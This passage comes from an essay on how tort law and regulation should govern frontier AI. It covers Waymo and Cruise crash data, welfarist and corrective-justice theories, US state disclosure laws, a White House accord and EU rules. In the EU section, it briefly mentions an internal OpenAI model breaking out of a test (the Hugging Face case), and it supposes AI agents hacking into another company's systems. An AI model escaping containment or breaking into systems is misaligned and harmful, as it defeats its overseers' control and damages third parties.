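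The judge would have to decide what the agent most resembles. If it is like an employee, the company that uses it may have to pay for the harm it wrongfully causes, even if the company was careful. If it is like a faulty product, the claim may fall on the developer. If it is like a hammer, the person who used it is probably responsible. Lawyers for each side would argue for the comparison that suited them, and appeals courts might take years to settle on one. Until then, developers would know they could be sued but not what they had to do to avoid losing.

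Weil considers it one of liability's main advantages that it doesn't depend on forecasts. An approval system works only if officials can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and experts disagree too much about AI to guide them clearly. Weil adds that politics tends to amplify such disagreements, so the resulting rules may be far too loose or far too strict. Under liability, a company that thinks its model is safe can release it before the disagreement is settled, and will pay a great deal only if it is wrong.

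This argument is strong on compensation but weaker on prevention. The optimistic developer in the testing example would release its model to everyone and learn that it was wrong only after causing $100 billion of harm. If society can repair the harm and the company can pay for it, the mistake is expensive but the next developer will be more careful, which is how courts have improved many ordinary products.

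Some harms can't be undone. If somebody makes a virus with a model's help, a court can't order the company to withdraw the virus, and any precedent comes too late for the people who died. A judge could forbid the model's release beforehand, but would then have to decide how likely the harm was. Liability would lose its advantage, because the judge would face the same disagreement among experts as a regulator. Weil's argument therefore works best for frequent and repairable harms, such as fraud by AI agents.

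### The case against hurried laws

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues more broadly for leaving new technology to the existing law of torts, contracts and crimes. Dickinson describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first hailed the printing press as a "divine art" but later feared it would undermine the Church's authority. Novels, comic books, film, radio and video games all caused similar alarm.

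Dickinson expects hurried laws to turn out badly because legislators lack the detailed, changing knowledge needed to write good rules. Large companies also have the most influence over the drafting and can best afford to comply. For example, Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, and Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating there. Rules also become hard to change, because revising them takes so many procedures that agencies often don't try. A general principle such as the duty to take reasonable care doesn't go out of date in the same way.

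The point about revision is the most persuasive one for AI. A rule written around the models of early 2025 would have been badly out of date by the autumn of 2026. Todd's evidence also supports Dickinson's view that people are poor at predicting technology, but the errors were mostly in expecting progress later than it came. If that pattern continues, waiting for the technology to settle could mean acting only after the harm has occurred.

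The historical examples also support Dickinson's argument better than AI may. People who feared comic books overestimated the harm, but comic books could not break into another company's servers. That mistake is little evidence about a technology whose own makers report dangerous abilities. Dickinson accepts new legislation if it is rare, modest and general. A short statute requiring limited testing before a wide release might come fairly close to that.

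Courts can discourage invention too. Gans cites a 2022 study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The uncertainty came from liability law, and no new regulator was involved. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, but a 35% fall is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that relying on lawsuits doesn't interfere with invention.

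### Old hazards and new ones

Huber's complaint applied to agencies as well as courts. In his 1983 article "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", he argued that the law treats new hazards more strictly than old ones. The maker of a new drug or pesticide must usually prove that it is safe before selling it, whereas officials must usually prove that a product already in use is dangerous before they can remove it. Gillette and Krier summarise the complaint as being that new technologies face scrutiny that riskier old ones never underwent and could not survive.

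Delaying a new technology for review leads to more deaths when it is safer than the one it would replace. Suppose an old drug kills 100 patients a year and a new one would kill 20. A three-year review of the new drug would lead to 240 extra deaths. The review may still be worthwhile if new drugs sometimes have hidden defects. If one in ten has a defect that would kill 5,000 people before anybody noticed, on average the review prevents 500 deaths and the delay causes 216. If only one in 50 has such a defect, the review prevents 100 deaths and the delay causes 235.

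Huber thought the second case more typical. His rules of thumb were that new technologies are generally safer than old ones, and that mass-produced or centralised ones are generally safer than those people manage for themselves. Airliners are safer than cars, and professional pest control is safer than people spraying their own gardens. These examples are convincing when measured by expected deaths, but in each the new technology does the same job as the old one. Some uses of frontier AI, such as medical advice, are like that. But a model that can find unknown flaws in software also gives people a new ability, which doesn't replace an older hazard.

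### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars replace an older hazard, human driving, and their crashes are unusually well recorded. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes figures comparing its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
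|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

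Waymo counts its crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports that federal law requires. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the human rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

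The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's cities have little snow. The human figures include drunk drivers, so Waymo may have a smaller lead over sober, attentive drivers. Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone, since American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical and notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than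 data for human drivers. The exact percentage is open to argument, but two different methods found a large difference.

### One collision in San Francisco

A single crash affected the future of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, far more than any average crash rate did. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

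Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the facts. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators that left out the dragging. General Motors, which had spent about $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition.

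A welfare analyst would have learned almost nothing about Cruise's average safety from that crash. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At the rate Waymo uses for San Francisco, human drivers would have about two crashes with serious injuries over that distance on average. But officials investigating the individual case learned that the car did not recognise that a person was underneath it, and that the company was willing to hide this. No crash rate would have shown them either fact. A regulator that depends on companies' reports has good reason to suspend a company that files false reports.

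Huber's worry would apply if California had also stopped Waymo. Officials wouldn't ban all human drivers because one hit a pedestrian and fled. By Waymo's own figures, a ban on all driverless cars after the Cruise crash would have led to roughly 50 more serious crashes, because nearly all of Waymo's miles came later.

California drew a similar distinction in November 2026, when the DMV barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" but let the service continue on ordinary streets, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports 11 incidents in closed lanes in October and early November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to the company. The DMV could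 not have spotted the danger from Waymo's excellent safety averages, because they exclude freeways, and a worker could not have sued for damages over a near miss. The narrow order addressed the new danger while preserving the safety gains elsewhere.

Land Line also reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California by November 19. Without figures for the miles each company drove, this count mostly shows that Waymo has the most cars on the road.

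### The missing baseline for frontier models

Nobody can yet produce a table like Waymo's for a frontier model. A mile of city driving carries a fairly consistent risk, but a conversation with a chatbot may be about a recipe or chest pain. Harm from a chatbot is also harder to count than crashes, which leave damaged cars and often a police report, because a person who follows bad advice may never connect it with what happened next. And it's unclear what to compare the model with, since without it some users would have asked a doctor, others would have searched the web, and many would have done nothing.

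Developers also replace their models every few months, so by the time researchers have measured the harm from one, many users have moved to another. Waymo updates its software too, but its cars still do the same job on much the same streets. Other drivers rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, but people who want to misuse a model search for its weaknesses and share what they find, so a low rate of harm this year may not last.

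For a single use, a regulator could get much closer to a baseline. It could require the maker of the medical service to keep conversation records, link a sample of consenting users to their hospital records, and give some people access a few months before others. Comparing the two groups would show whether the service saved lives on balance, although the study would have to be very large because deaths are rare.

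No such study could measure the chance of a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1 in 1,000 per release, researchers would need to see about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe, and the industry has produced far fewer frontier models than that.

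## Whether benefits to many can justify harm to a few

Better data would show how many deaths a model prevents and how many it causes, but would not settle what its maker owes to the people it harms. Suppose everyone agreed that a hypothetical medical service prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 100, including the death of a man who mistook his heart attack for indigestion. His family could accept both figures and still believe the maker owes them something.

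### The argument from total welfare

The argument for judging rules by total welfare has three premises.

1. Lawmakers should judge a rule only by its effects on people's well-being.
2. If a rule leaves people better off in total than the alternatives would, it is the best rule.
3. The people who gain from such a rule could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead.

The third premise is meant to ease the worry about the losers, but it requires only that the winners could compensate them. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. The medical service passes because its users gain $10 billion and lose $1 billion. Charging each user $100 would raise enough to pay every bereaved family $10 million, but the service passes even if nobody collects the charge or pays the families.

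Deaths make the test harder to apply. Before the year begins, nobody knows who will die, and the average user gets $1,000 worth of safety in return for $100 worth of risk, which most people would accept. Once someone has died, there may be no sum for which that person would have agreed to die. Economists therefore ask whether people would accept the risk before anyone knows who will die. This is reasonable for the service's users, who receive the benefit along with the risk, but less reasonable for a stranger whom somebody else's AI agent might injure, since the stranger may get nothing in return.

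Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard wrote the best-known modern defence of the first premise, *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003). They count anything that matters to a person as part of that person's well-being, including art, concern for others and satisfaction at seeing criminals punished. But they give fairness no weight beyond what people feel about it. They leave the second premise open, since they do not say how an analyst should combine everyone's well-being into one judgement. In their 2001 article, they explicitly exempt concern about unequal incomes from their criticism of fairness. A reader can therefore accept their main claim and still refuse simply to add up gains and losses.

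### A fair rule that hurts everyone

Kaplow and Shavell argue that anyone who gives fairness independent weight must sometimes prefer a rule that makes everyone worse off. Their example is a society of identical people who are each the injurer as often as the victim.

Suppose everyone in a town both drives and walks. Each person could take extra car trips that are worth $200 to the driver but do $300 of expected harm to pedestrians, however carefully people drive. Under negligence, a careful driver pays no damages, so everyone takes the trips. Each person gains $200 as a driver but loses $300 as a pedestrian, and ends up $100 worse off. Under strict liability, the trips would cost the driver $300 in damages, so nobody takes them. Someone who believes that only wrongdoers should pay will still prefer negligence, even though everyone in the town would be better off under strict liability.

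Kaplow and Shavell concede that cases like the town rarely, if ever, arise in practice. The example still matters to them because several moral tests, including the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, require people to judge a rule as if they might be on either side of it.

They also give a general proof that doesn't assume identical people. Suppose a lawmaker prefers a fair rule to an unfair one that produces slightly more well-being. Imagine a third rule that is just as unfair as the second and produces as much well-being, but spreads the extra well-being across everyone. Everyone is better off under the third rule than under the fair one, yet the lawmaker still prefers the fair one.

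The proof assumes continuity, which means roughly that a tiny change in the amount of a good can't abruptly reverse a strong preference. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004) applies this condition to a single good. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang objected that a fully general result needs further strong assumptions, including transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Kaplow and Shavell replied that the critics had still conceded the main point, because any particular society that follows a principle of fairness may run into the conflict.

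Richard Craswell suggested following fairness except where it would make everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this exception can make a lawmaker's preferences circular. Suppose policy A is perfectly fair, B is somewhat unfair, and C is very unfair but leaves everyone better off than A. On grounds of fairness, the lawmaker prefers A to B and B to C, but the exception requires preferring C to A. The exception also makes rights oddly sensitive to small amounts of money. If an unfair policy costs each person the equivalent of $1,000, the unfairness is ignored when everyone receives a fraction of a cent more than $1,000, but counts in full if even one person receives exactly $1,000.

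These are serious problems for anyone who wants to use fairness to rank every possible policy. They weaken the idea that some people should not have to bear losses for the benefit of others less. Nobody in the town of identical drivers is in that position, because everyone gains and loses the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell think a principle that fails in such a simple case deserves no trust in complicated ones, but the case is simple partly because it has no minority for the principle to protect.

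### The claim against the wrongdoer

Corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, concerns the relationship between the person who commits an injustice and the person who suffers it. *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice* (Weinrib, 2001) argues that tort law rests on this relationship. When a court holds the maker of the medical service liable to the man's family, it decides that the maker committed the same injustice that the man suffered. The same reason must therefore justify both the family's claim and the maker's liability.

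For Weinrib, a judge may consider only reasons that connect what the maker did to what happened to the man. The maker's wealth and the family's poverty are not reasons to hold the maker liable, because each concerns only one side. General benefits to society are also excluded, because the survival of 1,000 other users doesn't change what the maker did to this one.

Weinrib finds support in existing law. Someone who loses money through another person's carelessness may have no claim, while someone whose rights are violated can sometimes win a token sum without having lost anything. The law doesn't generally require people to save a stranger's life. These rules would be surprising if courts existed to maximise welfare. But they are evidence only of what the law is, and a reformer could reply that it should change. Weinrib has accepted elsewhere that society might be better off with a no-fault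 compensation scheme.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American law professors, agree that tort law is about wrongs but differ on what follows from one. Oberdiek (2020), reviewing their book *Recognizing Wrongs*, explains that they think a wrong gives the victim a power to take the wrongdoer to court, which they call civil recourse, rather than automatically creating a duty to pay. *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* (2021) quotes their principle that the victim may "enlist the state's aid in enforcing that right". They draw the justification from John Locke's theory of government by consent, arguing that people would have little reason to accept a state's authority if it gave them no way to hold those who wronged them to account.

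Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that tort law lets almost nobody except the victim sue, which is hard to explain if its purpose is deterrence. An economist could answer that victims usually know most about the injury and have the best reason to act. That answer is good for ordinary accidents but weaker where a regulator already has the evidence and could impose a fine.

### With and without compensation

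Under both theories, the family has a claim only if the maker did something wrong. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the maker ignored a $1 million repair that would have saved ten of the 100 people, and that the man was one of the ten. A welfare analyst would also condemn this decision, because the repair would have cost 10 cents per user and removed a one-in-a-million chance of death, a benefit worth $10 to each user. Everyone agrees that the maker should have made the repair, but they disagree about why it should pay now.

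First, suppose the maker pays each of the ten families $10 million after they sue. The welfare analyst sees the payment as only a transfer, useful because the threat of having to pay encourages care. For Weinrib, it corrects the injustice as far as money can, because it goes from the party that did wrong to the party that suffered. In his view, the same amount from taxpayers would make each family just as rich but would not correct the injustice between the family and the maker.

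Goldberg and Zipursky would object if the government made the company pay but took away the family's right to sue, because the family could no longer hold the company accountable for the death. Kaplow and Shavell can also count this loss, but only as a preference. If the family valued a day in court at $50,000 and a trial cost $2 million without making anyone more careful, Kaplow and Shavell would forgo the trial.

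Suppose the government abolishes such suits and fines the maker $100 million instead. The fine gives the maker the same reason to be careful as ten awards of $10 million would, and nobody has to pay for ten trials. The policy also passes Kaldor and Hicks's test even though the ten families receive nothing, because the winners could still compensate them.

A welfarist who cares about distribution could object that the families may now be poor. That objection would not apply if the man had been rich or well insured, but his family would still have the same claim under corrective justice. Corrective justice seems more convincing here, because it is hard to see why a dead man's savings should reduce what the company owes for ignoring a cheap repair.

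The other 90 families would get nothing under either theory if reasonable care would not have saved their relatives, because the maker would have committed no wrong under negligence. Weinrib notes that not every harm is an injustice. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that their account probably doesn't fit cases where a defendant must pay without having broken a legal standard. A welfare analyst might do more for these families by recommending compulsory life insurance for users, which would pay out however careful the maker had been. Protecting individual rights therefore doesn't always help the few more than pursuing total welfare does.

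### Weights for people who have less

Another objection to totals is that they don't show who bears the losses. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to let companies replace call-centre workers with AI. The change would save one million customers $100 each and cost 20,000 workers $4,000 each. An analyst can give the workers' losses more weight, on the ground that a dollar matters more to someone with less money.

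| | Customers' gain | Workers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| A worker's dollar counts double | $100 million | $160 million | −$60 million |

Any weight above 1.25 reverses the result, so the analyst has to defend the choice of weight. The revoked 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed federal agencies to use such weights.

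Kaplow and Shavell think governments can usually deal with distribution more directly through taxes and benefits. In this example, the legislature would allow the change and then tax the customers to support the workers. This is a good answer if the legislature does both. If it never passes the tax, the workers go uncompensated even though someone could have paid them.

Distributional weights help with the workers' problem but not with the bereaved family's, because they depend on how well off people are, and the family's claim depends on what the company did. Giving extra weight to deaths that a product causes would change the analyst's conclusion only if the weight exceeded ten, since the service causes 100 deaths and prevents 1,000. The analyst would then reject a service that saves 900 lives on balance. A right to damages lets the service continue and makes the company pay for its wrongs.

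### Rawls on judges and legislators

Utilitarianism is the view that people should aim for the greatest total well-being. The philosopher John Rawls later became one of its leading critics, but in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) he defended it against the charge that it would justify punishing the innocent. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying a particular act within it. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father can answer that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father can answer that it protects everyone else. Judges justify their decisions in the first way, by looking back at what the person did, while legislators justify theirs in the second, by looking ahead to the effects on society.

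Rawls applied the distinction to punishment and promises, but he thought it was especially relevant to legal reasoning, and it extends naturally to tort law. A legislature could compare how negligence and strict liability affect total welfare and enact the better rule. A judge would then ask only whether the maker had broken that rule and whether this had caused the man's death.

A legislature that cares only about welfare can have good reason to forbid judges to consider it. Rawls illustrated this with an imaginary institution called "telishment", under which officials may frame an innocent man whenever they think it will stop a wave of crime. Nobody could easily check the officials, and people would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be framed next. Rawls concluded that telishment would almost certainly do more harm than good, so a utilitarian would reject it.

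A similar power in tort law would let judges quietly dismiss a sound claim whenever the defendant's product did enough good. The man's family would not know whether they had lost because the maker was careful or because its product was useful. Makers of popular products would take less care because they would expect this protection. Rawls compared punishment to a price system, which is useless if people learn the price only after they have agreed to buy. Damages likewise influence behaviour through what people expect to pay.

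The division still leaves room for arguments about welfare. In Rawls's baseball example, a player may argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but can't ask for a fourth strike while batting. Similarly, the maker may tell a legislature that strict liability would deprive the public of a valuable service, but can't use this as a defence once strict liability is the law. Judges may also weigh welfare where the rules allow it. For example, a legislature could tell them to count the lives that would be lost because of a precaution when they apply the Hand test.

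So welfare can guide the choice of rules while courts protect claims under them, at least where a legislature has written the rules. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether a concern for welfare would lead people to adopt a system that judges run on other principles. Rawls's answer is largely a prediction that telishment would work badly. But a legislature might predict that abolishing all claims against medical AI would work well, because lawsuits could drive away a useful service. It could abolish them openly and apply the law to everyone. Rawls's distinction protects the family from a judge who decides cases by their total effects, but not from a legislature that chooses rules on the same basis.

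### Where the division breaks down

Judges made much of tort law themselves, unlike Rawls's judge, who carries out the legislator's wishes. Goldberg and Zipursky say courts began with familiar wrongs and gradually added others as people brought new claims. AI is likely to extend this process. One judge has already let Megan Garcia treat a chatbot app as a product in her lawsuit. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care so that people can recover damages for economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong.

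A judge who accepted that proposal would create a rule and apply it to the developer in the same case. The developer might then have to pay under a rule that did not exist when it released the model. Rawls's definition of punishment excludes this because it requires the law to exist before the offence. If the judge instead refused to widen the duty because it would slow useful innovation, the injured person would lose the case for the benefit of strangers, which the division was supposed to prevent.

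Goldberg and Zipursky want judges to develop the law by reasoning about the two parties and the community's accepted standards rather than the social good. Oberdiek objects that accepted standards show what people believe is wrong, which may differ from what is wrong. He thinks civil recourse may justify the family's right to sue, but not the duties the suit depends on. Kaplow and Shavell similarly object that corrective justice requires wrongdoers to pay but needs a separate theory to identify them.

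This gap is especially wide for AI. People broadly agree that a surgeon should not operate drunk, but they have no settled view on how cautious a chatbot should be about chest pain. Whichever theory of tort is correct, a judge will probably have to consider how different standards would affect users in general. The judge can limit the unfairness by stating a standard that would apply to every similar company, however useful its product, but would still, in a sense, be legislating.

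The other objection is that some rights are supposed to limit the rules themselves. Rawls mentions the standard of seeking the greatest benefit to society without violating anyone's rights, but he does not pursue it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that efficiency cannot justify practices that undermine basic rights.

Suppose a statute lets developers test an experimental diagnostic model on unconscious emergency patients without their consent. The tests will kill ten patients, but the knowledge gained will save 1,000 others. The statute is public and applies to everyone, so it lacks telishment's secrecy. A judge who follows Rawls's division would have to enforce it. A constitutional court that struck it down would be judging the rule itself, and would have to hold that a net gain of 990 lives did not justify it.

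Kaplow and Shavell would count the public's alarm as a harm, and perhaps also the deaths of people afraid to go to hospital. If the statute still increased overall welfare, they would attribute the remaining sense that it is wrong to social norms. People learn not to use others without their consent because this norm makes everyday life go better, and Kaplow and Shavell think lawmakers should not treat such norms as independent principles. But the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. People presumably also learn to care about strangers' well-being, and welfarism depends on that concern.

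A right against every risk of death would be far too strong, since it would rule out cars, most medicines and the medical service. Unlike the service's users, the emergency patients did not choose their risk, although they might have agreed to the statute beforehand if they had known that it would save 100 people for each one it killed. Whether that is enough to justify the statute depends on whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. The same question arises when a company releases a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because most of the people at risk will never have used the model or had any say in its release.

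## Laws and proposals that combine the two methods

People who never agreed to a model's release can still elect legislators, and several legislatures have written rules for frontier AI. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophes, but don't limit how much risk a developer may take. They leave officials, courts and the public to act on the information.

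### Three state disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

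This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The hypothetical medical service causes 100 deaths a year, but each in a separate incident, so they fall outside the definition. California leaves them to ordinary tort law. Shavell's theory supports roughly this division between regulation and tort law.

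Amendments weakened the bill shortly before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also replaced public disclosure of assessments of models that companies use only internally with confidential summaries to the state. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the new bill.

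New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027. SB 315 is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

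A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns enough for SB 53's main duties to apply. The fines alone will probably not change how anyone builds a model, so the effect of these laws depends on what other people do with the information.

Congress may also override state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have blocked many state rules on AI development for three years, but not laws of general applicability. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft borrowed most of the states' definitions but allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so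 many state laws.

### What agencies and courts can do with disclosures

Suppose a developer's published framework promises to isolate every test of a model's hacking ability from the internet. An analyst can compare this promise with other companies' frameworks to find out what the industry already does, and use that as the baseline for a welfare analysis. Incident reports show how often isolation fails. If the developer skips the isolation and its agents break into another company, the victim's lawyers can quote the promise in court as evidence of negligence. An independent auditor's report may also provide some of the expert evidence that claimants have trouble finding.

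Confidential reports help an agency more than a claimant, who has to know enough to start a lawsuit before discovery can begin.

Companies can also produce the required documents without making their products much safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to a business. The vendor chooses how open to inspection it will be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The business then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can punish the vendor only if somebody has evidence.

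In equilibrium, the vendor is exactly as open as its customers require. It spends on safety only as far as it fears exposure. Customers who would find it expensive to switch vendors monitor less, because they could do little about any problem they found. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing.

| Setting | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audits | 37% |
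| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0% |

The audits matter most here because, by the model's formula, they would eliminate the harm even if switching stayed expensive. But the example assumes very good audits, which expose the vendor to more than five times as much enforcement as its required paperwork does. Real audits may fall well short of that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, warns that the proposal's audits and comparable safety reports depend on methods that don't exist yet.

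Burnat and Davidson also find that liability for the outcome makes the vendor spend more on safety even when proper inspection is impossible. That is a good reason to keep damages suits alongside audits, at least for harms that victims can trace to a particular company.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document includes a specific request for companies to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

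Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The text does acknowledge that turning the four steps into law may make sense.

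The White House later gave the companies until December 31, 2026 to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place, and set a deadline of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they know the minimum standards.

Nobody had to estimate costs and benefits to write the accord. No court can enforce it directly, but it could still affect lawsuits. If the six companies settle on a common way to contain their agents, a claimant could use that method to show what reasonable care requires. If a company advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord, state attorneys general could also bring the kind of consumer-law suit that eight of them have brought against OpenAI.

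### The European Union

European law gives officials much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

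This is regulation before harm, but not quite welfare analysis. The Act requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, but it doesn't require the Commission to calculate whether the benefits of each restriction exceed the costs. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. A developer whose internal model broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face case, could argue that the exemption applies.

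In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to strengthen liability for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Negligence claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

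A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. If the man who mistook his heart attack for indigestion had lived in Europe, his family would have to prove that the medical service was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused his death. They would not have to prove that the maker was careless.

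The directive makes this easier to prove. Once the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a regulator's findings can help a family win its case. If the technology is so complex that the family would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect, the family need only show that the defect or effect is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

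Hugging Face could not have used these rules, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. The defence could protect many frontier developers, because so much about their models is unknown, but it doesn't cover defects that a company could have discovered and didn't look for.

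### Compliance as a defence

European regulators and courts can both hold a company accountable for the same harm. Some economists think a company that satisfies its regulator should sometimes be safe from lawsuits. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer start from the fact that courts make mistakes. If a careful company might still lose a large lawsuit, it may decide not to offer a useful product.

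Suppose a start-up wants to offer a medical service like the one in the earlier example. It would take every reasonable precaution and earn $200 million a year. The service would bring society a net benefit of $9 billion, but would also cause deaths valued at $1 billion that reasonable care could not prevent. If there is a 30% chance that a jury will wrongly find the company careless and make it pay for all the deaths, its expected damages are $300 million, so it will not enter the market and society will lose the $9 billion.

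A regulator could inspect the start-up beforehand and certify that it is careful. If the certificate blocked lawsuits, the start-up would go ahead. But the inspector may also make mistakes and certify careless companies, which would then face no liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore conclude that compliance should end liability in some situations and only reduce damages in others. In this example, halving the damages would be enough, because the start-up would expect to pay $150 million and still make a profit. A careless company certified by mistake would have to pay for half of the harm it did.

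US law already varies in this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) detailed approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection keep the damages a jury had awarded, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

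The main objection to a complete shield is that companies would have no reason to exceed the standard, as Gillette and Krier argued against Huber. The two-firm example that illustrated Shavell's model shows how expensive this can be. With a $9 million standard and ordinary liability, the firms' combined cost to society was $193 million. If meeting the standard ended liability, the large firm would cut its spending on care from $34 million to $9 million, and the combined cost would rise to $518 million. The regulator could bring the cost back down to $198 million by raising the standard to $49 million, but only if it knew enough to choose that figure.

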